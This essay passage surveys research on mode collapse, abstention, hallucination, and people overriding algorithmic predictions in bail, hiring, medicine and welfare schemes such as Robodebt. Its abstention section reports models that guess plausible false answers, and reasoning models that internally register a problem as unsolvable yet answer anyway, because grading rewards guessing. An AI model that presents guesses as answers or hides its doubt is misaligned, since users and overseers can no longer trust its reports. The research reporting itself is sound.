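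They present this result as an answer to Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that the remedy has to come from training. One version of *Artificial Hivemind* is milder than the wording they quote, treating training as one part of a broader remedy. It also says that the unrelated pairs were never meant as a matched baseline.

### Why the typical answer wins

One possible cause of mode collapse is that raters like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They describe the reward for an answer as

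r(y) = true value + α × log π₀(y)

where the base model's probability π₀(y) measures how typical the answer is. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, and checked whether the more typical answer in each pair got a higher rating for helpfulness. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

With this reward, answers of equal true value end up with probabilities proportional to

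π₀(y)^(1 + α/β)

Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α is 0, training doesn't change these proportions. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6 and the first joke's share rises to 95%. A mild preference for the familiar is enough to make the model tell the most common joke almost every time, even though the other two are just as good.

The estimate of α may be too high, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable. Typical text does have some advantages, since earlier research cited in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that generated text is worse when it is very improbable as well as when it is very predictable. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes how strongly the model prefers predictable writing when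 judging, so a model that writes in a narrower style doesn't necessarily judge by narrower standards.

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no retraining. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of a single joke. *Verbalized Sampling* compares this with asking for one answer at a time and asking for a list without probabilities. The scores below are averages across several models, and a higher score means more varied answers.

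| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a list by itself accounts for between 59% and 89% of the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that the probabilities added little. In a test of simple questions with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers when asked for all of them and 87% when the request included probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with the probabilities, at 94% against 92%.

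Whichever prompt works best, these results show that post-training hadn't deleted the other jokes. Zhang and colleagues estimate that their method recovers about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. The extra variety can also improve training data. They fine-tuned a smaller model on 1,000 maths questions written by GPT-4.1. The smaller model's average accuracy on three maths tests, initially 27.2%, fell to 26.1% with questions written one at a time, but rose to 30.5% with questions from plain lists and 32.7% with questions from lists with probabilities.

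### One attempt or a hundred

In mathematics, a narrower range can mean that a model solves fewer problems, even if it is right more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of at least one success is

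1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on one attempt has risen from 5% to 45%. But with 14 or more attempts at each problem, the base model solves more on average, and with 128 it will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can still solve only the first.

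Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. On every maths test, the trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one test, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Another trained model led by nearly 30% on a single attempt, but its base model overtook it with more attempts.

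A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so the researchers also read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. On one test, both models reached the right answer to 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of them and the trained model to 23, so luck doesn't explain the base model's results. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the model loses some of the rarer ones.

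Someone who asks a question once is better off with the trained model. The base model's extra solutions help only if the user can make many attempts and recognise the right one, for example with a program that tests code. A caseworker with 128 suggested plans has no such program to identify the right one.

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods. The range of problems their trained models could solve often shrank as training continued, which suggests that longer training with the same methods wouldn't help. But they think training on a larger scale, or on tasks in which a model acts over many turns, might add new abilities. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, widened the range of problems a model could solve.

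Other researchers think altered reinforcement learning can do this too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do when the training follows a curriculum. *PRISM* (2026) teaches a model to produce different kinds of answer on demand before reinforcement learning begins, so that the training has more kinds of correct solution to reward. In maths and code, models trained this way kept variety that was lost when training began from the standard starting point. Yue and colleagues also tested models that were small by the standards of late 2026, so their results don't set a limit on what current systems can do.

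### Reward, data or decoding

The remedy for mode collapse depends on where it starts. Decoding is the easiest part to test because developers can change it without changing the model. Jiang and colleagues tried a decoding method called min-p, which is meant to increase variety, but 61% of the pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that no one has shown that min-p increases variety, so its failure proves little about other methods.

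A study by Liu, summarised in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), provides better evidence that decoding isn't the main cause. Liu followed models through the stages of training and found that fine-tuning on example answers preserved variety, while training on preferences reduced it. After preference training, the models gave only one answer, in different words, to 40% to 79% of the questions in one test. The narrowing was already present in the probabilities before any decoding rule picked a token.

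Raters' taste for typical text is a plausible explanation for models that learn from preferences, but it can't explain Yue and colleagues' maths results, because a program checked those answers and no rater judged their style. A more likely cause is that the reward scores each attempt separately. Five copies of one correct solution get the same total reward as five different correct solutions, so the objective gives no extra reward for keeping the rarer ones.

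A designer can include variety in the objective. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) treats decoding as an optimisation problem. If the objective contains only the model's scores, the solution is always to pick the most likely token. The paper adds a term for the chance that a batch of samples will cover the good alternatives, and a penalty for departing from the model's probabilities. On 500 maths problems, this raised the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters from 53.0% to 71.6%. The gain was largest at high temperatures, where ordinary sampling is most varied but least reliable. The new decoder maximises its objective as strictly as the old one did, so the improvement comes from the change in objective.

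Measures of variety also need care, because a model that makes fewer mistakes usually gives a smaller range of answers. Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Canberra 60% of the time, Sydney 30% and Melbourne 10%. By the measure Schaeffer and colleagues used for ideas, it has about 2.5 effective answers. If training raises Canberra to 99%, the number falls to about 1.1, but nothing useful is lost. The questions in Liu's test come from TruthfulQA, which was designed to elicit popular falsehoods from models. Repeating a single answer to such a question is an improvement if the answer is true and a serious fault if it is false, but the count of distinct answers is the same in both cases.

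Narrowing does harm when it removes answers worth having. The three jokes were equally good, so a user who asks for several loses something when one joke has a 95% share. The lost maths solutions were correct, although only a user with a checker would benefit from them. If a model advising the employment office suggests forklift driving in all 50 runs, the office should check whether the lost plans included worthwhile ones, such as bookkeeping, or only nursing diplomas that cost too much. Too much variety can also be a fault, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) claims that fine-tuning can correct both problems.

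### When a model should say it doesn't know

The best response to some questions is to give no answer or to ask for more information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 sets of such questions. Some questions had unknown answers, some left out necessary details, and some depended on personal opinion, so the benchmark includes versions of all three kinds of ambiguity. Others had false premises or relied on outdated information.

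The models often answered when they should have abstained, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in maths and science, which this training focuses on. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

In some cases, the doubt exists inside the model but doesn't reach the user. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem has a solution, but fail to abstain when it has none. This finding closely resembles claim 2, that the output hides margins and doubts.

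Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way developers train and grade models. A model hallucinates when it makes a plausible but false statement. Kalai and colleagues compare such a model to a student who guesses in an exam because a blank answer is sure to earn nothing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. The rule that told the doctor when to treat applies here too, and a guess with probability p of being right pays whenever

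p > c / (1 + c)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" does. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. If it loses 9 points, the chance must be above 90%.

Penalising wrong answers can change how models rank. For example, two models might both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One guesses at the remaining 40 and gets 4 right, while the other says "I don't know". The guesser wins by 64 to 60 if wrong answers aren't penalised, but loses by 28 to 60 if each one deducts a point.

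According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), most tests still mark answers simply as right or wrong, so the best strategy is never to abstain. The reward that Yue and colleagues describe for maths training works the same way, giving 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, including an admission of doubt. This reward may explain why reasoning models got worse at abstaining in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests. Another possible explanation is that maths training sets consist mostly of problems with solutions, so the models get little practice with problems that have none. Retraining a model on the same problems with a penalty for wrong answers would help separate the effect of the reward from that of the data.

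Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the tests that already dominate the leaderboards. They think extra tests for hallucination won't help while the main tests still reward guessing. Their proposal doesn't require developers to stop maximising test scores, because a model that guesses under one scoring rule should abstain under another.

Someone still has to choose the penalty. With a penalty of 9 points, a model with an 85% chance of being right should say nothing, although a doctor who was short of ideas might want to hear its suggestion. The model also has to estimate its own accuracy well. If it thinks it has a 60% chance of being right when the real chance is 40%, then with a penalty of 1 point it will keep guessing and lose an average of 0.2 points per guess.

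A penalty for wrong answers helps only when the test has a right answer. For questions with several good answers, Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each item. They found that reward models' scores matched people's average ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed. Part of this drop was inevitable, since any imperfect judge does worse without the easy cases. But it still causes trouble in training, because a reward model that scores two equally good answers differently trains the language model to favour one of them for no reason.

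Questions that lack a necessary detail need another change to the scoring. If someone asks a chatbot which course a 52-year-old warehouse worker should take, a good first response might be to ask whether he can lift heavy loads and work nights. That response would get no marks on a test whose answer key lists "forklift course", whatever the penalty for a wrong answer.

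## Studies of people overriding statistical predictions

### The broken leg

A caseworker who asks the man those two questions may learn that he can't lift heavy loads, which would give her a good reason to overrule software that recommends the forklift course. The American psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic case of this kind in the 1950s. A sociologist has a formula that uses a professor's age, subject and introversion to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. No sensible person would stick with that prediction after hearing from the family doctor that the professor has just broken his leg.

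The broken leg is a very strong case for discretion. Anyone can check that the leg is broken, and the injury affects tonight's plans far more than the professor's age or subject does. The formula leaves it out because broken legs are rare, and nobody in the sociologist's sample of several hundred people had one. The observer doesn't need data on how often people with broken legs go to the cinema, because she already knows that such injuries keep people at home.

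Meehl thought few of the reasons clinicians gave for overruling a formula were this good. A psychologist may sense that a patient is more hostile than his test results suggest, but a colleague might not agree, and hostility might not predict the outcome. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust wrote that clinicians who can override a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones.

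This can happen even to an observant person. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 people have a "broken leg" that makes the formula wrong, and that the formula is right about 90% of the rest, or 891 people. An observer spots 9 of the 10 broken legs but mistakenly thinks 5% of the other people have one too. If she reverses the formula's yes-or-no prediction for everyone she picks out, she corrects 9 errors caused by broken legs and about 5 others by luck, but spoils about 45 correct predictions. The number of correct predictions falls from 891 to about 860. Reversing predictions raises accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases she picks out, and here it is wrong in about a quarter of them.

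The personality psychologist Gordon Allport objected to applying group statistics to individuals. He argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. Meehl replied that frequencies still matter in a single case. A person who had to play Russian roulette once would choose a revolver with one bullet over one with five.

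### Clinicians against formulas

By 1954, when Meehl published a book on the question, about 20 studies had compared informal judgement with a statistical method. The statistical method did at least as well in all of them, though a few were hard to classify. In this literature, a "clinical" prediction is one a person makes by weighing the information mentally, whether or not she works in a clinic.

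Grove and co-authors' 2000 meta-analysis covered 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, about half of the total, the two were roughly equal. Experience didn't close the gap. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, which counts against the idea that caseworkers will find the exceptions by talking to people.

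A later meta-analysis by Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) drew on 67 studies of mental health practitioners. It found that statistical methods were somewhat more accurate overall, and 13% more accurate in its most stringent sample. The gap varied with the type of prediction and the amount of information available.

One explanation is that people are better at gathering information than at combining it. Kuncel (2013) reports that earlier reviews consistently reached this conclusion, and that using an equation rather than a person to combine the facts mattered more than which equation was used. This suggests that the caseworker should ask about the man's back and type in the answer, and the software should calculate how much weight to give it. But the software can't learn how much weight to give a fact that, like the broken leg, has never appeared in the records.

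Untrained people sometimes predict almost as accurately as a formula. Dressel and Farid showed 400 online participants short descriptions of real defendants. The participants predicted reoffending with 62% accuracy, against 65% for the COMPAS algorithm. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports a repeat of the experiment with nearly the same result, but algorithms did better than people on three other sets of data. The gap was especially wide when participants weren't told after each answer whether they were right. Judges who set bail are usually in that position, because they hear about a mistake weeks later, if at all.

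Most of these studies compare a person's predictions with a formula's. They are weaker evidence about people who see the formula's prediction and only occasionally override it. Researchers have to study those overrides in courts, firms and hospitals, where some of the outcomes they need don't exist.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers see outcomes only for the people whom a judge released or a firm hired. Nobody can find out whether a defendant jailed until trial would have turned up if released, or how a rejected applicant would have performed. The judge or firm may also have chosen people for reasons that aren't in the records.

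Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. The judge releases 50 who came to court with their families, and 10% of them miss their trial. She jails the other 50, 40% of whom would have missed theirs. A researcher who assumes that the jailed defendants are like the released ones will estimate that 10% of all 100 would miss trial if released. He will give the judge no credit for noticing the families, and will think an algorithm could safely release people she was right to jail.

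The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors dealt with this problem in a 2018 study of bail. They used records of about 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court. Their main check relies on some judges being more lenient than others and on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random.

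In an example of the method with invented numbers, lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 miss court. Stricter judges see a similar mix of people but release only 80, of whom 15 miss court. The researchers start with the lenient judges' 90, whose outcomes they know, and use the algorithm to pick the 10 riskiest to jail hypothetically. If 6 of those 10 missed court, then 12 of the remaining 80 did. The algorithm would have jailed as many people as the stricter judges did, with 12 missing court instead of 15, and the researchers don't have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. The method can't show what would happen if the algorithm released someone whom even lenient judges jail.

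In Kleinberg and his co-authors' simulation of a full change of policy, the algorithm either reduced crime (their shorthand for failing to appear) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. These larger figures depend on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so they are less secure than the comparison between lenient and strict judges. The study also found, without needing such estimates, that judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and that 56% of those released failed to appear.

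### Judges who overrule a recommendation

The New York judges didn't have Kleinberg's algorithm, so that study shows what might happen if it replaced them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendations and were free to ignore them, in a large mid-Atlantic city that was one of the first places in the United States to introduce a risk assessment for bail. The judges paid some attention to the recommendations, since release rates fell sharply at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain. But they often released people the algorithm rated high-risk and detained people it rated low-risk.

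A strict judge will see less misconduct (failures to appear or arrests for new crimes) than a lenient one simply because she releases fewer people. To separate strictness from skill, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved at her own release rate. If she releases 75% of defendants, they compare her results with those of releasing the 75% with the lowest risk scores.

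Some of that 75% were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how many would have committed misconduct if released. They looked at how misconduct rates changed from stricter to more lenient judges. Suppose that among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% see misconduct rates of 10%, 11% and 12%. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimate of 13% if everyone below that score went free. This estimate could be wrong because the trend might not be straight. Angelova and colleagues tried straight lines, lines fitted to nearby judges, and a more cautious method that extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated bounds for everyone else. All three gave similar results.

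On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the mean rate. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their exceptions at random. But the remaining 10% beat the algorithm, even after accounting for luck.

The judges who beat the algorithm resembled the other judges in age, politics, experience and how many people they released, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm didn't have.

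To test this, the researchers built another model that predicted each judge's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed the model's predictions of their decisions, so what they drew on from outside the records was useful. The weaker judges did worse than the model's predictions and would have improved by sticking to their own usual pattern. For example, they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk.

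The weaker judges also set money bail more often, while the better ones were much more likely to order counselling or drug treatment. In a survey, the better judges said that mental health, substance abuse and financial resources mattered more to them. The weaker ones put far more weight on demographic factors such as race.

Bail hearings do include "broken legs", exceptional facts that a statistical prediction misses, and some judges can spot them. A court can't identify these judges from their CVs, so it needs to record each judge's overrides and the outcomes. Angelova and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct policy on overrides, because strict rules would waste the skill of the best judges, while free discretion gives the others more chances to make mistakes.

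Whether a judge follows a recommendation depends on more than what she knows about the defendant. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. If a defendant commits a crime after being released, a judge who followed advice to release him can point to it, while one who went against advice is in an awkward position. A low rate of overrides may therefore mean that judges agree with the software or that they are afraid to disagree with it.

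### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for a low-skilled service job similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating and were encouraged to use it, but could hire whomever they liked. The sample from after the firms introduced the test included about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

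The main measure of success was how long workers stayed. This mattered to the firms because they paid for weeks of training and the median worker left after 99 days. Among people who had already left, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds. Workers also stayed longer at locations that had adopted the test than at those that hadn't yet. ERE's *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*, a trade-press article about the research, gives the improvement as 15%.

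Hoffman and colleagues count an exception whenever a manager hires a yellow applicant while passing over a green one, or a red applicant while passing over a yellow or green one. They can't observe how the rejected applicants would have done, so they compare managers with one another. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, even when their applicants had similar scores. If managers made exceptions only when they had noticed something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers.

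This evidence is weaker than evidence from randomly assigned judges. The records don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after three greens turned down offers appears to have overruled the test. Some managers may also have faced greens who were unusually weak in ways the test didn't capture. The researchers tried to limit both problems with further checks, but managers who made many exceptions may still have differed from the rest in other ways.

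The finding is also narrower than the title of ERE's article. No firm in the study hired by test score alone, so nobody knows whether that would have worked better than letting managers make a few exceptions. ERE quotes the researchers as blaming bias or poor judgement for managers' use of discretion. In their 2017 revision, the researchers write more carefully that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, "not only because they have superior private information".

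### Doctors with AI advice

Evidence from medicine is more mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which measurable differences between patients didn't justify most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Another found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know more. In a third, an algorithm's predictions made radiologists' decisions more accurate on average only when the radiologists also had information about the patient's background.

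Language models give a different kind of advice, because a doctor can question them. In a randomised trial that Goh and colleagues published in 2025, 92 doctors answered questions about managing patients in written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who had only the usual sources. But they scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, so there was no sign that their own judgement improved on its answers. This second comparison was too imprecise to rule out a difference of several points in either direction.

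One limitation is that GPT-4 came out in 2023, and newer models are much stronger. A bigger one for this question is that the doctor and the model get the same text. In person, the doctor might see the patient wince or notice that he has lost weight. A written case leaves out the kind of information that would justify overruling the model.

People helped by an algorithm often fail to outperform the better of the two working alone. A 2021 review by Hemmer and colleagues found 53 articles that reported results for people alone, an algorithm alone and people with the algorithm's help. The combination did best in only 16. The advice may still have helped in many of the others, because people can improve with help and still do worse than the algorithm alone.

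### What counts as a mistake

All of these studies need a measure of success, and critics of optimisation can object to the measures. Suppose a judge can release only one of two defendants. A mother of three small children has a 20% chance of missing court, and a man with no dependants has a 15% chance. Releasing the mother raises the expected number of missed court appearances by 0.05, which counts against the judge in a study like Angelova's. But the judge may think the added risk is worth taking to keep three children out of care. Critics say the objective leaves out things of value, and researchers can't refute them by scoring judges on that same objective.

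Kleinberg and his co-authors checked whether the algorithm reduced failures to appear in court only by allowing more violence or more racial inequality. They found that it could reduce every type of crime and racial disparities too. Angelova and colleagues got similar results whether they counted only failures to appear, only new crimes or only violent ones, and within groups defined by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge. In the hiring study, exceptions were not linked to higher output per hour, which is evidence against the idea that managers gave up loyal workers to get faster ones. But only some of the firms supplied output figures.

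None of these checks covers the mother's children. Angelova and colleagues also point out that the law in their setting lets bail judges consider a defendant's circumstances only if they affect the risk of misconduct. A judge who releases the mother for her children's sake is therefore not following the law. But a critic may think the law is wrong, and studies of misconduct rates can't settle whether it is.

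Even so, the objection doesn't justify most of the overrides. The weaker judges were more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else, released before trial, had been arrested for a serious violent crime. It is hard to see what humane purpose this would serve. These judges also put more emphasis on race, which doesn't look like concern for families. And because the study compares judges at their own release rates, wanting fewer people in jail doesn't by itself make a judge look worse.

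The objection also applies to the judges who did well. A judge who never considers children may find it easier to beat an algorithm that also ignores them, so the top 10% are the best at predicting misconduct but not necessarily the best judges.

The evidence rules out the assumption that people who override a formula must be responding to something important that it missed. Defenders of discretion could test their view by recording which defendants are carers and checking whether judges' exceptions favour them. The employment office could ask caseworkers to write down the reason for each override, then contact the applicants a year later to ask about their health and families as well as their jobs. If the men caseworkers moved to bookkeeping had fewer injuries and could still look after their parents, a slightly lower employment rate wouldn't show that the caseworkers were wrong.

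### Variation between judges

Inconsistency is another drawback of human discretion, however success is measured. In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that unexplained differences between judges are themselves unjust. They define noise as unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be the same. When underwriters at an insurance company priced the same cases independently, the typical difference between two of them was 55% of their average price, though executives had expected about 10%. In a court, noise on this scale would make a defendant's sentence depend on which judge heard the case.

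*Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* suggests two signs to look for in judges who barely respond to the facts. One is that legally irrelevant features of a case influence their decisions, since these have more influence when a judge has only weak views about the relevant ones. The other is that researchers can predict a decision before the judge has heard the case. The article applies these ideas to half a million American asylum decisions by 441 judges. If a model can predict most of a judge's rulings before the hearings, she probably isn't making many exceptions for what people tell her, even if the law gives her the discretion to do so.

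The usual reply is that a system can remove noise by removing differences in treatment that people deserve. Suppose half of offenders deserve two years in prison and half deserve six, for reasons that a rule doesn't mention. If the rule gives everyone four years, every sentence is off by two years and the average squared error is 4. Judges who see the reasons give the right sentence on average, but their sentences for the same case vary with a standard deviation of s years, so their average squared error is s². They do better than the rule if s is 1.5, with an error of 2.25, but much worse if s is 3, with an error of 9, even though the rule ignores a difference that matters.

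From 1987, binding guidelines in American federal courts set a narrow range for most sentences and treated family ties as not ordinarily relevant. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Crystal Yang, who co-wrote the bail study, found that differences between judges roughly doubled after that. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein have good reason to worry about this kind of increase. But some of it may have come from judges who could now take a defendant's children into account while their colleagues chose not to, and the total increase doesn't show how much.

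Separating noise from justified differences requires showing the same case to several people. If two caseworkers interview the same applicants separately and both move the men with bad backs to bookkeeping, their recommendations vary for a reason, even if the variation looks random in the records. If they disagree about the same man, one of them may have made a mistake, or both courses may be defensible. Either way, his course depends on which caseworker he sees. Software that always picked forklift driving would remove this element of chance, as would asking him which course he wants.

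## Evidence from deployed systems

Studies of overrides measure how often a person or a formula is right. Public inquiries can show how a mistake affected someone and whether anybody had the power to correct it. Three well-documented cases are an Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts, the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, and the score that ranks patients for liver transplants in the United Kingdom. The liver score comes closest to maximising an objective, though the Dutch tax office also ranked benefit applications by estimated risk.

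### Robodebt

Australia pays many benefits fortnightly, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, a scheme that became known as Robodebt tried to find people the government had overpaid. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated it, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview. The system compared the income recipients had declared with the income employers had reported to the tax office. If a recipient didn't explain a discrepancy, or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. It then recalculated the benefit from the averaged income and demanded the difference, with a 10% penalty.

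Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100 (invented figures, simpler than the real ones). A woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, or $2,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and claims the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights. She owes nothing, because she had no income while claiming. But averaging treats her as earning $1,000 in all 26 fortnights, which would entitle her to only $50 in each one. The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or $5,850 in total. With the 10% penalty, her bill is $6,435.

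Something very similar happened to Deanna Amato, who later brought the test case that led the government to admit the method was unlawful. She worked full-time for six months, then stopped to study and claimed a student benefit. Such cases were common. An analyst who reported to the Royal Commission writes in The Conversation that, among recipients with earnings, under 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income throughout the year. Different patterns of earnings can give the same annual total, just as different inputs can give the same argmax, and this total left out the detail that the law said should decide the payment.

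In principle, people could correct the figure, but only online and with payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters. Some letters went to old addresses, and people who never saw them got a debt by default. Others logged on and correctly confirmed the annual figure without being warned that the system would then average it. By late January 2017, according to the Commission's overview, the online system had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

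Some recipients appealed to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department corrected those people's debts but kept using averaging for everyone else. The rulings weren't published, so other recipients were unlikely to hear of them. When a woman named Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. A procedure for exceptions can therefore protect a bad rule, because people who win their appeals no longer have a reason to challenge it.

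The Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after receiving alleged debts. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved A$475 million in compensation. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, this is on top of about A$112 million distributed in 2022. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. In its 2015 budget, the government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

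The calculation can be done by hand and does not search for the best of several options, but the people who ran the scheme did have something like an objective. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection by an advocacy group, includes the finding that managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. A false debt counted as savings until somebody disproved it, so false debts made the scheme look more successful. This is proxy failure in the management of the scheme. A pilot had already implied that 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, a separate department from the one that ran the scheme, had also warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In optimisation terms, legality was a constraint, so the plan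 should have been rejected before anyone estimated its savings.

The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, including one for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review and published rules. The Attorney-General's department finished consulting on a framework in January 2025, but by November 2026 it had given no date for a draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026). Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill in September 2026, and the lower house was still considering it.

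Since November 2025, human assessors in Australia have had to enter facts about older people into a tool that classifies how much care funding each person can get. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that some people whose health had worsened were classified for less support, that assessors couldn't override the result, and that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a bill to make the tool support the assessors' judgement instead of replacing it, but as of mid-2026 the lower house had not passed it. An assessor who can't override the tool is like a caseworker who notices the bad back but can't act on it.

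### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch childcare allowance covers part of parents' childcare costs, depending on their income. The tax office pays it in advance and checks later whether the parents were entitled to it. For years it applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which parents who couldn't show that they had paid their full share of the costs had to return the entire allowance.

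Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, the allowance covers 90% of it, and a mother has to pay the remaining €1,000. She can prove that she paid €900 of that. A proportionate rule would accept costs of €9,900, of which the allowance covers €8,910, so she would repay €90. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would repay the full €9,000.

From 2013 the tax office also used a statistical model to give applications a risk score, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Picking the top of a ranked list is optimisation in the ordinary sense. An April 2022 analysis, described in a Dutch senate document (Eerste Kamer, 2024), found that one of the model's indicators had a discriminatory effect. The people it selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality. Separately, the tax office has admitted singling out about 11,000 families for scrutiny as dual nationals (DutchNews.nl,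 2021).

The model and the law did different amounts of damage, and a simple calculation can separate them. Suppose 1,000 random checks would find 100 parents like this mother, and 1,000 checks chosen by the model find 200.

| How staff choose whom to check | Repayments under a proportionate rule | Repayments under the all-or-nothing rule |
|---|---|---|
| At random | €9,000 | €900,000 |
| By risk score | €18,000 | €1,800,000 |

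In this example the model doubles the total and the law multiplies it by a hundred. The model also affects who has to pay, which matters a great deal if the indicators single out poor families and foreigners. But removing the model would have left other parents facing the same ruinous demands. In 2023 the accountants PwC found that one wider use of the scores, in joint work between agencies, hadn't directly led to corrections or stopped payments, but that finding doesn't cover the model's main use, which was choosing whom to check.

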